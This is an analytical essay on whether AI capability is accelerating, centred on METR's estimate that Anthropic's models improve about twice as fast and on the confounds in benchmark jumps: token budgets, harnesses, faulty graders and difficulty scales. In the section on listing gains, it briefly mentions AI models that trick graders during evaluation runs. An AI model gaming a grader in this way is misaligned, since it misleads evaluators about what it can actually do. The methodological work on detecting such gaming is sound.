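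The main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the period from March 2024 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

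The confidence interval leaves out some of the largest uncertainties. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that it covers the error in each model's score but not the choice of models. It also depends on one set of assumptions about task difficulty. Under other assumptions, METR got estimates from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

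The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives the same figure. According to Bot Mutiny, METR gave two possible explanations for the gap. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, in which case the company started from a higher level and has accelerated less than it seems. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, so including other developers' models distorts the comparison.

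METR had a good reason to reject a one-off jump as the full explanation, because it could see models that the public could not. Anthropic's Mythos models, which appeared in 2026, scored far above its earlier Opus models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped at Mythos but otherwise continued at the same rate. In Mowshowitz's view, the unreleased models rule that out, and including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. An outside evaluator would have had to wait for these later results. According to Brinsa, METR dated the unreleased models by when most Anthropic employees got access, so that it could place them on the same timeline as public models.

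The public evidence was shaky, because whether the acceleration looks slight or large in Epoch AI's scores depends on one release. Anthropic's ECI score rose by about 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. From there to Claude Opus 4.8 in late May 2026, it rose by about 16 points a year, or 1.3 times as fast. Claude Fable 5 came out twelve days later, and ending the second period with that model instead gives 22 points a year, or 1.7 times the rate of the first period.

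Outsiders cannot fully check METR's conclusion. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", with the stated aim of withholding information that could help other developers move faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions covered important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. The AECI results are only the public part of METR's case. The redacted evidence may well make the case stronger, but readers cannot verify that.

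### A jump and a steeper slope together

Even if a jump alone doesn't explain the data, a jump plus a smaller acceleration might. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with different trend lines in the LessWrong thread *dprkay's Shortform*. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also matched the data quite well. Starting the steeper slope ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview raised that ratio to 1.69. The delay allows time for researchers to learn to use a new AI model and to train the next one with its help.

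Adding a jump lowers the estimated acceleration from 90% to between 60% and 70%. As in the invented index, the step accounts for part of the rise, so less of it is attributed to the slope. dprkay suspects that the rate has in fact roughly doubled, but only recently, and that it was closer to 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026.

The data are too limited to choose between these fits. dprkay points out that the error bars are very large and the whole pattern might be noise. Two of the unreleased models also share dates with public ones, and dprkay thinks they are versions of the same underlying models. If so, they add less evidence than independent models would.

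A larger model could plausibly explain a jump at Mythos. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, cites leaked information that the model belongs to a new tier larger than Opus. If Anthropic trained it with an unusually large amount of computing power, the pace might slow again once computing power returned to trend. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. dprkay first took this as a reason to leave out a jump, but notes that METR's view may apply only to the change in slope.

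Another objection concerns the cause of the steeper slope. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, separates the ECI trend by company. OpenAI's rate roughly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, while Anthropic's did not change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. Each company therefore sped up once, rather than the whole industry speeding up twice. nostalgebraist suggests that the second change may just be the same improvement in training, reaching Anthropic a year later.

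On that view, Anthropic's steeper slope is real and may last, but it is not a sign that AI has begun to accelerate AI research. If so, evaluators should look at each company's trend as well as the combined one, which can steepen merely because a faster-growing company becomes a larger part of it. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes this effect in AI companies' revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the combined growth rate rose as Anthropic's share did.

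METR attributes more of the change to AI. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and that other factors probably influenced the initial speed-up in late 2025. The reasons for that estimate are mostly redacted, so outsiders still can't answer nostalgebraist's question.

### Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration"

The difference between a step and a slope has practical consequences at Anthropic. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of rules for managing severe risks, includes a threshold for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the two conditions in the July 2026 version:

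- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as at the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
- The speed-up is plausibly due to AI automating that research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

A single jump would not meet the first condition, which compares rates. The ratio also depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with March 2024 to October 2025, which Brinsa notes was a relatively slow period for Anthropic. The policy calls for the fastest sustained rate as the baseline, which could be higher and would then make the ratio smaller.

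In its public August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company was less confident in this than before because its most concrete tests were reaching their ceiling. But according to Brinsa, the private version's central estimate was just below two, and METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of its indicators.

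METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic later said in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the company has already met it.

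The public figures do not settle this. The estimate of 1.9 has an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so the true value could be above or below two, and dprkay's fit with a jump gives a value below two. A clear answer would take many months, but the policy does not require one. Anthropic only has to expect a doubling, with AI as a plausible cause. That is sensible for a warning threshold, because several more generations of AI models may be released before the acceleration can be proved from a trend line.

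### When several steps look like a slope

Even with more data, this check can mistake a series of one-off steps for a faster trend. If the index that was rising by 10 points a year also gained 5 points every six months, each time because a different shared blocker was removed, the new models would be 5, 10 and 15 points above the old line, exactly as if the rate had doubled. Even if the developer released models continually, their scores would form a staircase that was never more than 2.5 points from a straight line. With errors of two points per score, an evaluator would need many models between the steps to notice them.

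The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If models are overcoming a series of blockers, progress returns to 10 points a year once no large clusters of unsolved tasks remain. But if models keep overcoming blockers for years on tasks with little in common, the distinction no longer matters, because that is a lasting and general rise in the rate of improvement.

A single change can also speed up progress for a while instead of causing one sudden jump. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It attributed the difference to the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, when such training would take up a sizable share of computing budgets and could no longer grow so fast. If that slowdown comes, the faster growth will have been one long step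 rather than a lasting trend. Progress was still rapid when Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026, so any slowdown has yet to show.

Acceleration from AI research assistants could fade in a similar way. Cotra explains that faster research uses up the easy ideas faster, so each further improvement takes more work. A fixed boost to researchers' productivity would therefore speed up progress only temporarily. Unless computing power grows faster too, the boost has to keep growing to sustain the higher rate. Cotra expects that it will, since each new AI model should be a better assistant than the last.

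## Did the test conditions or the difficulty scale create the jump?

Scores are comparable only if every AI model took the same test under the same conditions. Before crediting a jump to the newest model, an evaluator needs to know whether the older ones had as many tokens and attempts, and the same tools and scoring.

### Token budgets

Evaluators cap the number of tokens an AI model can use on each attempt because long attempts cost money. Until recently the cap made little difference, since most models soon got stuck and wasted any extra tokens. In March 2026, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reported that this had changed. AISI and the security company Irregular ran private hacking tests on models released through November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. All the models did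 better with larger budgets, but the newer ones gained more. There were about 8% of AISI's tasks that the models solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this holds outside hacking. The researchers ran three successive models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI on five benchmarks, using the same harness, and compared scores at the amount of inference compute evaluators usually allow with scores at a much larger amount.

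| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
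| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains varied a lot between AI models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 tasks. Even so, the token budget clearly matters much more on some benchmarks than on others. The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because the usual budgets are already large. In July, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported a gain of about 25% on those benchmarks when the budget rose from 1 to 10 million tokens.

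A low token cap also cuts off the longest tasks first, and those tasks best separate the newest models from their predecessors. AISI found that the number of tokens an AI model needs for a task grows almost in proportion to the time a skilled human needs. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions.

On AISI's hacking tasks, one recent model's 80% time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours when the token limit increased from 2.5 million to 50 million. AISI had earlier estimated that these horizons double every 4.7 months, and at that rate a sixfold increase equals about a year of progress. An evaluator who raised the limit only for the newest model would see a large jump caused entirely by that change.

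Giving every model the same token cap avoids that error, but the measured rate of progress still depends on how high the cap is. For AI models released over the past year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper with a cap of 50 million tokens than with one of 2.5 million. Results at the lower cap show what users can get cheaply, while those at the higher cap are closer to what a well-funded attacker could do.

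Larger budgets do not explain all of the progress between generations. McFadyen and colleagues compared AI models at the same large budgets and counted a task as solved if a model succeeded in at least two separate attempts. Newer models solved more tasks on every benchmark in this comparison, and on several the gains were concentrated among the harder tasks.

### Attempts, agent software and scoring

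Extra attempts can raise a score even more cheaply than extra tokens. If an AI model has a probability p of solving a task, and its attempts are independent, its chance of solving the task at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If an AI model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has a 67% chance of solving the task at least once in five attempts. Extra attempts usually help less than this, because AI models tend to succeed or fail consistently at a given task.

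McFadyen and colleagues also let the models submit several answers within one attempt. This raised scores by 6 points on FrontierMath and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with counting only the first answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when the models were told whether each answer was right and 9 when they were not. A developer who allows retries with feedback is therefore running an easier test.

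The harness can also affect the score. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench with two harnesses, OpenAI's own Codex and a simpler one called Terminus-2. The model scored about 20 points higher with Codex under the standard time limits, but most of the gap disappeared when the researchers extended the limits to 32 times their original length. Codex had mainly made the model faster, which a developer could easily have mistaken for greater ability.

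Scoring can also change. Buchanan and colleagues audited the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found faults in 28. Some graders rejected correct solutions. One required a database file to stay identical byte for byte, although this requirement wasn't in the instructions. Other tasks had stopped working because software packages or websites had changed since the benchmark came out. The researchers fixed the faults, released version 2.1, and ran 19 combinations of AI model and harness on both versions.

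The ranking stayed almost the same, but some scores rose by more than 10 points. On five tasks, the success rate went from 15% or less to over 50%. A faulty grader can look much like a shared blocker, because in both cases every AI model fails certain tasks until later models suddenly pass them. But repairing the grader also raises the scores of older models that were already solving those tasks.

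Stronger models tended to gain more from the repairs because most of the repaired tasks were hard, and the two weakest combinations scored lower. Comparing a new model's score on version 2.1 with an old model's published score on 2.0 would therefore exaggerate the difference. Running both on 2.1 may still show a wider gap than 2.0 did, but in that case the wider gap is real, and the faulty tasks had made it look smaller.

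The tasks may also have been in an AI model's training data. After Claude Opus 4.6 did very well on some public tasks, METR asked Anthropic whether it had trained on them. Anthropic said it had not, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation, though such checks can miss training on close imitations of the tasks. The model's time horizon does fall when METR leaves out the public tasks. A better test is to write new tasks of the same kind and run the old and new AI models on them. If the jump comes from familiarity with the original tasks, it should mostly vanish on the new ones.

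### Rerunning the older AI model

The clearest way to separate an AI model's effect on the score from the effect of its test conditions is to run both the old and new models under both the old and new conditions. The hypothetical developer's third AI model solved 48 tasks out of 100, and its fourth solved 70. Suppose the developer also switched to a better harness and a larger token budget for the fourth model. The four runs might give these results.

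| AI model | Old conditions | New conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Third | 48 | 56 |
| Fourth | 61 | 70 |

The new conditions account for 8 or 9 tasks, and the change of AI model accounts for 13 or 14. The model's share is still well above the 4 tasks expected from the trend, so the evaluator has a real jump to explain, though a much smaller one than in the headline figures.

For this comparison, both models need the same task version, grader, tools and number of attempts. An evaluator can compare scores at several token caps without separate runs by giving each model a large budget, recording when each success came, and calculating what the score would have been with a smaller one. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of AI models that attack and defend computer systems, considers this kind of paired comparison the most credible evidence about budgets. It is less reliable if the models know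 their budgets, because a model with few tokens left may work differently.

Rerunning old models can be expensive. Some tests of frontier models now need hundreds of millions of tokens, according to AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026). An evaluator who can't afford a full rerun could rerun a random sample of tasks. Rerunning only the tasks that the new model solved and the old one failed would be misleading, because it leaves out any tasks on which the old model did better.

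Even equal budgets can favour one AI model over another. A time limit favours a fast model, a shared harness favours the model whose developer trained it with that harness, and a token limit favours a model trained with a similar limit. *Budget Internalization* (2026) reports that training three small AI models on mathematics problems with limits of between 1,000 and 8,000 tokens made them more accurate within the limit but reduced how much they gained from extra tokens. By contrast, a large budget best suits the recent models that Tillman (2026) describes in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, which keep improving when given far more computing power than they ever used on one task in training.

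Any single budget can favor one AI model over the other, so the evaluator should compare them over a wide range of budgets. If the new model leads by a similar margin throughout, the choice of budget did not create the jump. If it leads only at large budgets, it has become better at using long attempts, which is a narrower gain than general improvement. If its score is still rising at the largest budget, the test has measured only a lower bound on what it can do.

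### Many tasks at one difficulty

A jump that passes all these checks can still come from how the benchmark measures ability. Suppose the developer's AI models improve by one unit of ability per release, from 10 to 14, and each model solves every task whose difficulty is no higher than its ability. The benchmark has four tasks at each difficulty level from 1 to 12, 22 tasks at level 13, four at level 14, and 26 harder ones.

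| AI model | Ability | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 40 |
| Second | 11 | 44 |
| Third | 12 | 48 |
| Fourth | 13 | 70 |
| Fifth | 14 | 74 |

The score jumps by 22 although ability has risen at a constant rate, simply because so many tasks are bunched at level 13.

Real AI models don't pass a task every time once they reach a certain level, but the effect is the same. In the item-response model, a small rise in ability, Δθ, changes the chance of success on a task by about

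a × p(1 − p) × Δθ

where p is the current chance of success and a is the sharpness of the task. This is largest when p is 50%, and only about a fifth as large when p is 5% or 95%. A benchmark therefore responds most strongly when an AI model has an even chance on most of its tasks.

Tasks bunched at one difficulty level need not share a skill. The 22 tasks at level 13 might include a geometry proof, a software bug and a question about contract law. With bunching, success depends only on difficulty, so the fourth model should also do better than the older ones on level-13 tasks in other benchmarks, whatever their subject. If the tasks instead have a shared blocker, the older models fail even easy tasks that need the missing skill and solve harder ones that don't.

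This test needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the same results. Suppose 22 tasks share a blocker, so every older AI model fails them and the new one solves most. A statistical model that estimates difficulty from those successes and failures will rate all 22 as about equally hard and just beyond the older models' ability. The evaluator then can't tell a shared blocker from tasks that are bunched at one level of difficulty. Human completion times are one such independent measure, but they distort the scale in other ways.

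### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI models by the same amount. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested that assumption on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight line with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces:

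log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

Here p is the chance of success, α is the AI model's ability, t is the time the task takes a human, and f converts that time into difficulty for AI. All 26 AI models share the same f and the same β, and f never decreases as tasks get longer. If f were a straight line, this would be METR's formula with one steepness for every AI model.

The fitted curve was close to straight over most of its range but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. METR's tasks of those lengths are about equally difficult, so an AI model needs only a small gain in ability to raise its horizon from about 2 minutes to 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

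Nguyen and Fithian also fitted a fuller statistical model, in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty, tasks from the same family tend to be alike, and an AI model's repeated attempts at a task can have related results. If the attempts were independent, an AI model should succeed every time or fail every time in about 60% of cases, but the actual figure was 83%. An evaluator therefore learns much less from eight attempts at one task than from one attempt at each of eight tasks.

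A flexible curve can fit noise, so the researchers divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Both of their statistical models predicted better than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era.

For the strongest AI models, the old and new curves nearly coincide. The flat stretch may have exaggerated some earlier jumps, but it can't explain those of 2026. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They found that their ability estimates, after rescaling, match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's chart may therefore be a better guide to ability than to the length of task an AI model can complete. They warn that longer tasks could contain another flat stretch,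 which a straight-line fit would not reveal.

### The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6

Few tasks remain at the top of the scale, so Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours depends heavily on the shape of the curve that METR fits. METR's usual curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but AI models occasionally fail them. Fitting those failures makes the whole curve shallower. With no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the far end, a shallower curve crosses 50% success at a longer task length.

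METR demonstrated this in March 2026 by changing the data to show Opus 4.6 succeeding on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. METR explained in an earlier note (2026) that the curve has too few adjustable numbers to fit the easy and hard tasks separately, so a model that improves on very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon.

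METR then tried about a dozen other curves. The reasonable ones lowered the 50% horizons of recent AI models by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizons by up to 100%. The version that best predicted results on unseen task families used one steepness for all AI models, and it put Opus 4.6 at a little over eight hours. The old trend had pointed to about six and a half. Opus 4.6 was therefore either almost twice as far along as expected or only about 30% ahead, depending on a choice between two defensible curves. (Other AI models' estimates moved less, so the trend itself would not shift nearly as much.)

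### Errors in the human times

Human times are also imprecise. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. Where nobody had completed a task, researchers estimated its length, and 80% of those estimates fall within a factor of four. Long tasks have the worst data, with human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in METR (2026).

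Noise in the task times also biases the results. The longest times in any noisy list are likely to be overestimates, so an AI model that solves those tasks gets too much credit. To estimate the size of the effect, METR added more noise to the times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, though METR considers the estimate very uncertain and could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. The adjustment made little difference to AI models before Opus 4.5, which is a concern because an error that inflates only the newest results can make steady progress look like acceleration.

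The November 2026 reanalysis by ErnestScribbler is more reassuring about the long-run trend. Doubling times held steady even when the inclusion of failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Large errors in the horizons can leave the doubling time alone because

log(c × h) = log c + log h

Multiplying every horizon by the same factor moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. Similarly, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too high, because tasks of equal length vary so much in difficulty, but finds that correcting this would shift forecasts by at most about a year.

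Only an error that changes with task length can alter the slope, and ErnestScribbler could not rule out one such error. If more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, they would have finished them faster than the people who did the easy tasks could have. The harder tasks would then look too short, and the true growth would be faster than measured.

METR's result and ErnestScribbler's are compatible. The doubling time comes from many AI models over several years, so lowering the last horizon by a third barely affects it. A claim that progress has just jumped, however, depends mainly on that last horizon.

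### Whether capability has a scale

None of these corrections answers Lewis's more basic objection that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size. An item-response model doesn't solve the problem, because its units depend on the assumed shape of the curve. The logistic curve makes a rise from 50% to 73% in the chance of success one unit, but a different curve could fit the data about as well and space the AI models differently. Without an assumption about the shape, the data only support a ranking of the models.

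Time horizons have real units, but Lewis points out that treating hours as a direct measure of progress gives absurd results. Opus 4.5's horizon was about five hours and Opus 4.6's was about seven hours longer, so one update would be a greater advance than the entire previous history of AI. Using the logarithm of the horizon avoids this conclusion, but that is also a choice of scale.

Lewis applies the argument to the acceleration that Epoch AI found in 2024. Many new benchmarks appeared around then, and they separated AI models about one and a half times as sharply as the older ones. That difference would make steady progress look like acceleration as models moved from the old tests to the new ones. METR's suite may have a similar change in sharpness where very short tasks give way to longer ones. If so, the ECI and the time horizons agree partly because both are distorted in the same way.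 WeirdML V2, a single benchmark with no such change, showed no acceleration. Lewis admits that the evidence is far from conclusive, but the explanation is a serious alternative to the view that reasoning models caused the whole acceleration.

The objection is strongest against claims of gradual acceleration. If horizons rise from 1 hour to 2, 4 and then 8, growth is accelerating when measured in hours but steady when measured in doublings, and we can't tell from the data which description is right.

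Changing the difficulty scale distorts sudden changes in pace less than gradual ones. Suppose a score y has been rising at rate r and switches abruptly to rate r′. Converting y to another scale g(y), where g is any smooth, increasing function with no flat spots, multiplies the rates just before and just after the switch by the same factor, g′(y). Their ratio is still r′/r, so an abrupt doubling of the pace is a doubling on both scales. This is exact only around the moment of the switch. Evaluators usually need about a year of later results to confirm a change in slope, and by then g′(y) may have changed, so the two scales may show different ratios.

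The calculation also fails if the scale has a kink, as Lewis suspects it does. Evaluators can look for one by comparing developers with different scores. A kink occurs at a particular score, so each developer's progress would seem to speed up when it reached that score, whatever the date. If several developers with very different scores sped up at the same time, a kink would be an unlikely explanation.

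Lewis's argument applies most strongly to comparisons of average rates over long periods, including Anthropic's threshold of a doubled pace. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration varied widely depending on the assumptions about task difficulty.

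## Which tasks were gained, and what do they share?

If a jump remains after the checks on test conditions and the difficulty scale, the evaluator can compare the old and new AI models task by task. The second invented benchmark has 60 ordinary tasks and 40 that also need a skill S. Its total rose from 32 to 48 whether the AI model learned S or improved in general, but all 16 extra successes came from the 40 tasks in the first case and only one did in the second. In a real benchmark, nobody knows at first which tasks belong together, so most of the work is finding sensible groups without using the results to choose them.

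### Listing the gains and losses

The evaluator starts with each AI model's success rate on each task, measured over several attempts under the same conditions. METR runs each task six times. Language models and keyword searches then flag possible cheating, and several people review the flagged runs, because an AI model that tricked the grader has not gained the skill. METR publishes its raw results, so outsiders can make the same comparison.

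Subtracting the old success rate from the new one gives each task's gain or loss. Losses matter because many tasks can switch between success and failure by luck. Suppose the AI model has learned only S, and each version gets one attempt per task. Both versions have an even chance at each of the 60 ordinary tasks, so there will be about 15 gains and 15 losses among them. Among the 40 tasks that need S, there will be about 17 gains and one loss.

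The list of gains then has 32 tasks, and almost half of them have nothing to do with S. Subtracting the losses gives the right answer, which is no net gain on the ordinary tasks and a net gain of 16 on the tasks that involve S. Real AI models switch between success and failure less often than this, since they tend to be consistent on a given task, but net gains are still safer to use.

### Labelling every task

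Next, the evaluator labels every task in the benchmark with the skills it needs, including the tasks that both AI models solved and those that neither solved. Finding that 60% of the gained tasks involve Python means little if 60% of the whole benchmark does too.

Evaluators should label the tasks before anyone looks at the results, because almost any set of 16 tasks has something in common. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 irrelevant labels, and each has a 5% chance of looking important by luck. If the labels are independent, the chance that at least one looks important is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Labellers can keep the results from influencing them by working only from the instructions and a human solution. Kwa and colleagues took a similar precaution with METR's shortest tasks, which were written before any AI model was run on them.

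A second person should label the tasks independently. Suppose the two labellers each mark 40 of the 100 tasks as needing S, and agree about 90 tasks. By chance alone they would agree about 52, since 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, gives the share of the remaining possible agreement that they reached:

κ = (0.90 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.79

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The ten disagreements here can still affect the result. If one labeller wrongly swapped five tasks that need S with five that don't, that person's "ordinary" group will seem to gain two tasks even though the AI model has learned only S. The two labellers should settle their disagreements before they see the results, or the evaluator can report the analysis under both sets of labels.

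Kwa and colleagues scored each of METR's longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or surroundings that change while the AI model works. AI models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both, so progress was not confined to tidy tasks.

### Comparing shares of the gain

The evaluator can then compare each label's share of the tasks with its share of the net gain. Suppose the labellers of the 100-task benchmark also recorded which tasks involve spreadsheets and which involve arithmetic, and that 24 of the 30 spreadsheet tasks and 20 of the 50 arithmetic tasks also need S.

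| Skill label | Share of tasks | Share of gain if the AI model learned S | Share of gain if it improved in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 40% | 100% | 6% |
| Spreadsheets | 30% | 60% | 13% |
| Arithmetic | 50% | 50% | 50% |

(The shares add up to more than 100% because a task can have several labels.)

In both cases, tasks that need arithmetic make up the same share of the gain as of all tasks, so arithmetic doesn't explain the gain. Tasks that need S account for the whole gain if the AI model has learned S, but for far less than their share if it has improved in general and still lacks S. An unusually low share can therefore reveal a skill that the new AI model still lacks.

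Spreadsheets look important in the first case only because most spreadsheet tasks also need S. The evaluator can separate overlapping labels by looking at tasks that have one label without the other. The 16 tasks that need S but no spreadsheet gain 6.4 successes, while the six that need a spreadsheet but not S gain none. If every task that needed either skill needed both, the results couldn't show which one the AI model had learned.

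A label's share of the tasks is a slightly unfair standard for judging its share of the gains, because an AI model can't gain a task it already solves every time. The old AI model failed 30 ordinary tasks and 38 that need S, so tasks needing S made up 56% of its failures. If the gains had been spread evenly across those failures, tasks needing S would have made up 56% of them rather than 40%. For this reason alone, a label that applies to many hard tasks will often have more than its share of gains.

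### Leaving out one cluster at a time

The evaluator can then remove the tasks with a given label and recompute both models' scores. Without the 40 tasks that need skill S, the old AI model solves 30 of the remaining 60. If the new model has only learned S, it also solves 30, and the jump is gone. If it has improved in general, it solves 45, and nearly all of the jump remains.

The result should be compared with the previous pace, since some improvement was expected anyway. If g had been rising by 0.05 per release, the ordinary tasks would have gained three successes each time. A rise from 30 to 33 would then match the previous pace, while a rise from 30 to 45 would be five times the usual gain.

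Removing the group with the biggest gain always shrinks the jump, even if the grouping is arbitrary. A fair comparison is to remove many random sets of the same size. Removing 40 random tasks leaves an average gain of 9.6 successes on the other 60. If removing the labelled group leaves far less gain than removing almost any of the random sets, the label probably reflects a real pattern. An evaluator who tests ten labels should compare the largest effect among them with the largest among ten random groupings, to allow for having had ten chances to find a large effect.

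The same release may also have removed two blockers. If two clusters each accounted for eight of the 16 successes, excluding either cluster would leave half the jump, which could be mistaken for general improvement. The evaluator should therefore also check which labels the remaining successes have.

Finally, scores on the remaining tasks need room to rise. If the old AI model had already solved 57 of the 60 ordinary tasks, a new model that was better at everything could have gained only three.

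### Why related tasks count as fewer observations

Forty tasks sound like a lot of evidence. But if all of them depend on S, their results rise together when an AI model learns S, and they reveal little about its other skills. Statisticians measure this with an effective number of observations. If each of n results has variance σ², and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

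σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

For independent results it would be σ²/n. The n related results are therefore worth as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 40 tasks with a correlation of 0.5, that is 40/20.5, or about 2. Doubling the cluster to 80 tasks hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here. Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces 40 tasks to about eight.

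On the 100-task benchmark, the cluster thus makes up 40% of the score but provides only about as much information about general ability as two ordinary tasks. The 40 tasks are still good evidence about S itself. When a cluster is very small, its gains can also easily be a coincidence. If three tasks share a label and the new AI model gains all three, the skill they share may be the cause, or they may have been the next easiest tasks the old model failed.

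### METR's task families

Many tasks in METR's benchmark share a template with other tasks. One family asks for crosswords of different sizes, and an AI model that can make a 3×3 crossword is more likely to be able to make a 5×5 one. METR groups its 228 tasks into about 80 families of one to 20 tasks and uses two safeguards to keep the larger families from dominating the results.

The first is to weight each task by 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family, so that the whole family has a weight of √n.

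| Tasks in family | Weight of each task | Weight of family | Effective number if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 4 | 1.9 |

This weighting is a compromise between counting every task equally and counting every family equally. If results within families have a correlation of 0.5, it still gives large families too much weight. Nguyen and Fithian avoid choosing weights by using a fuller statistical model that estimates from the data how similar the tasks in a family are. The choice has little effect on the horizons themselves, since METR found that dropping the weights changed them by less than 10%.

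The second safeguard, resampling by family, affects the confidence intervals. A computer draws families at random from the full list, with repeats allowed, until it has as many as the list contains. It then draws tasks within each chosen family and attempts within each task in the same way, and calculates the time horizon from the resulting sample. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times for their trend. Any given family is missing from about 37% of the samples, so if the horizon depends heavily on one family, it varies a lot between samples and the interval is wide.

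Both safeguards protect against clusters within a single family, but a shared blocker can affect tasks from many families. Suppose a cluster has five tasks, each the only task in its family. Each task then gets full weight, and with 79 families, all five are missing from only about 0.6% of the draws. The confidence interval therefore barely reflects what would happen without the cluster, so the evaluator has to remove it deliberately to find out.

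### Claude Opus 4.6 and the RE-Bench tasks

To check whether publishing some of its tasks had affected the results, METR recomputed AI models' time horizons in March 2026 without the 34 public tasks, which are about 15% of the suite. The 50% horizons of most models changed by no more than 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

The old trend implied about six and a half hours, so most of the apparent jump depended on the public tasks. At most six of these could have contributed to it, because Claude Opus 4.5 already succeeded every time on the others.

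| Public task | Opus 4.5 success rate | Opus 4.6 success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the small language model GPT-2 into a good chatbot (RE-Bench) | 0% | 100% |
| Get GPT-3.5 to solve contest problems in the language Rust (RE-Bench) | 25% | 100% |
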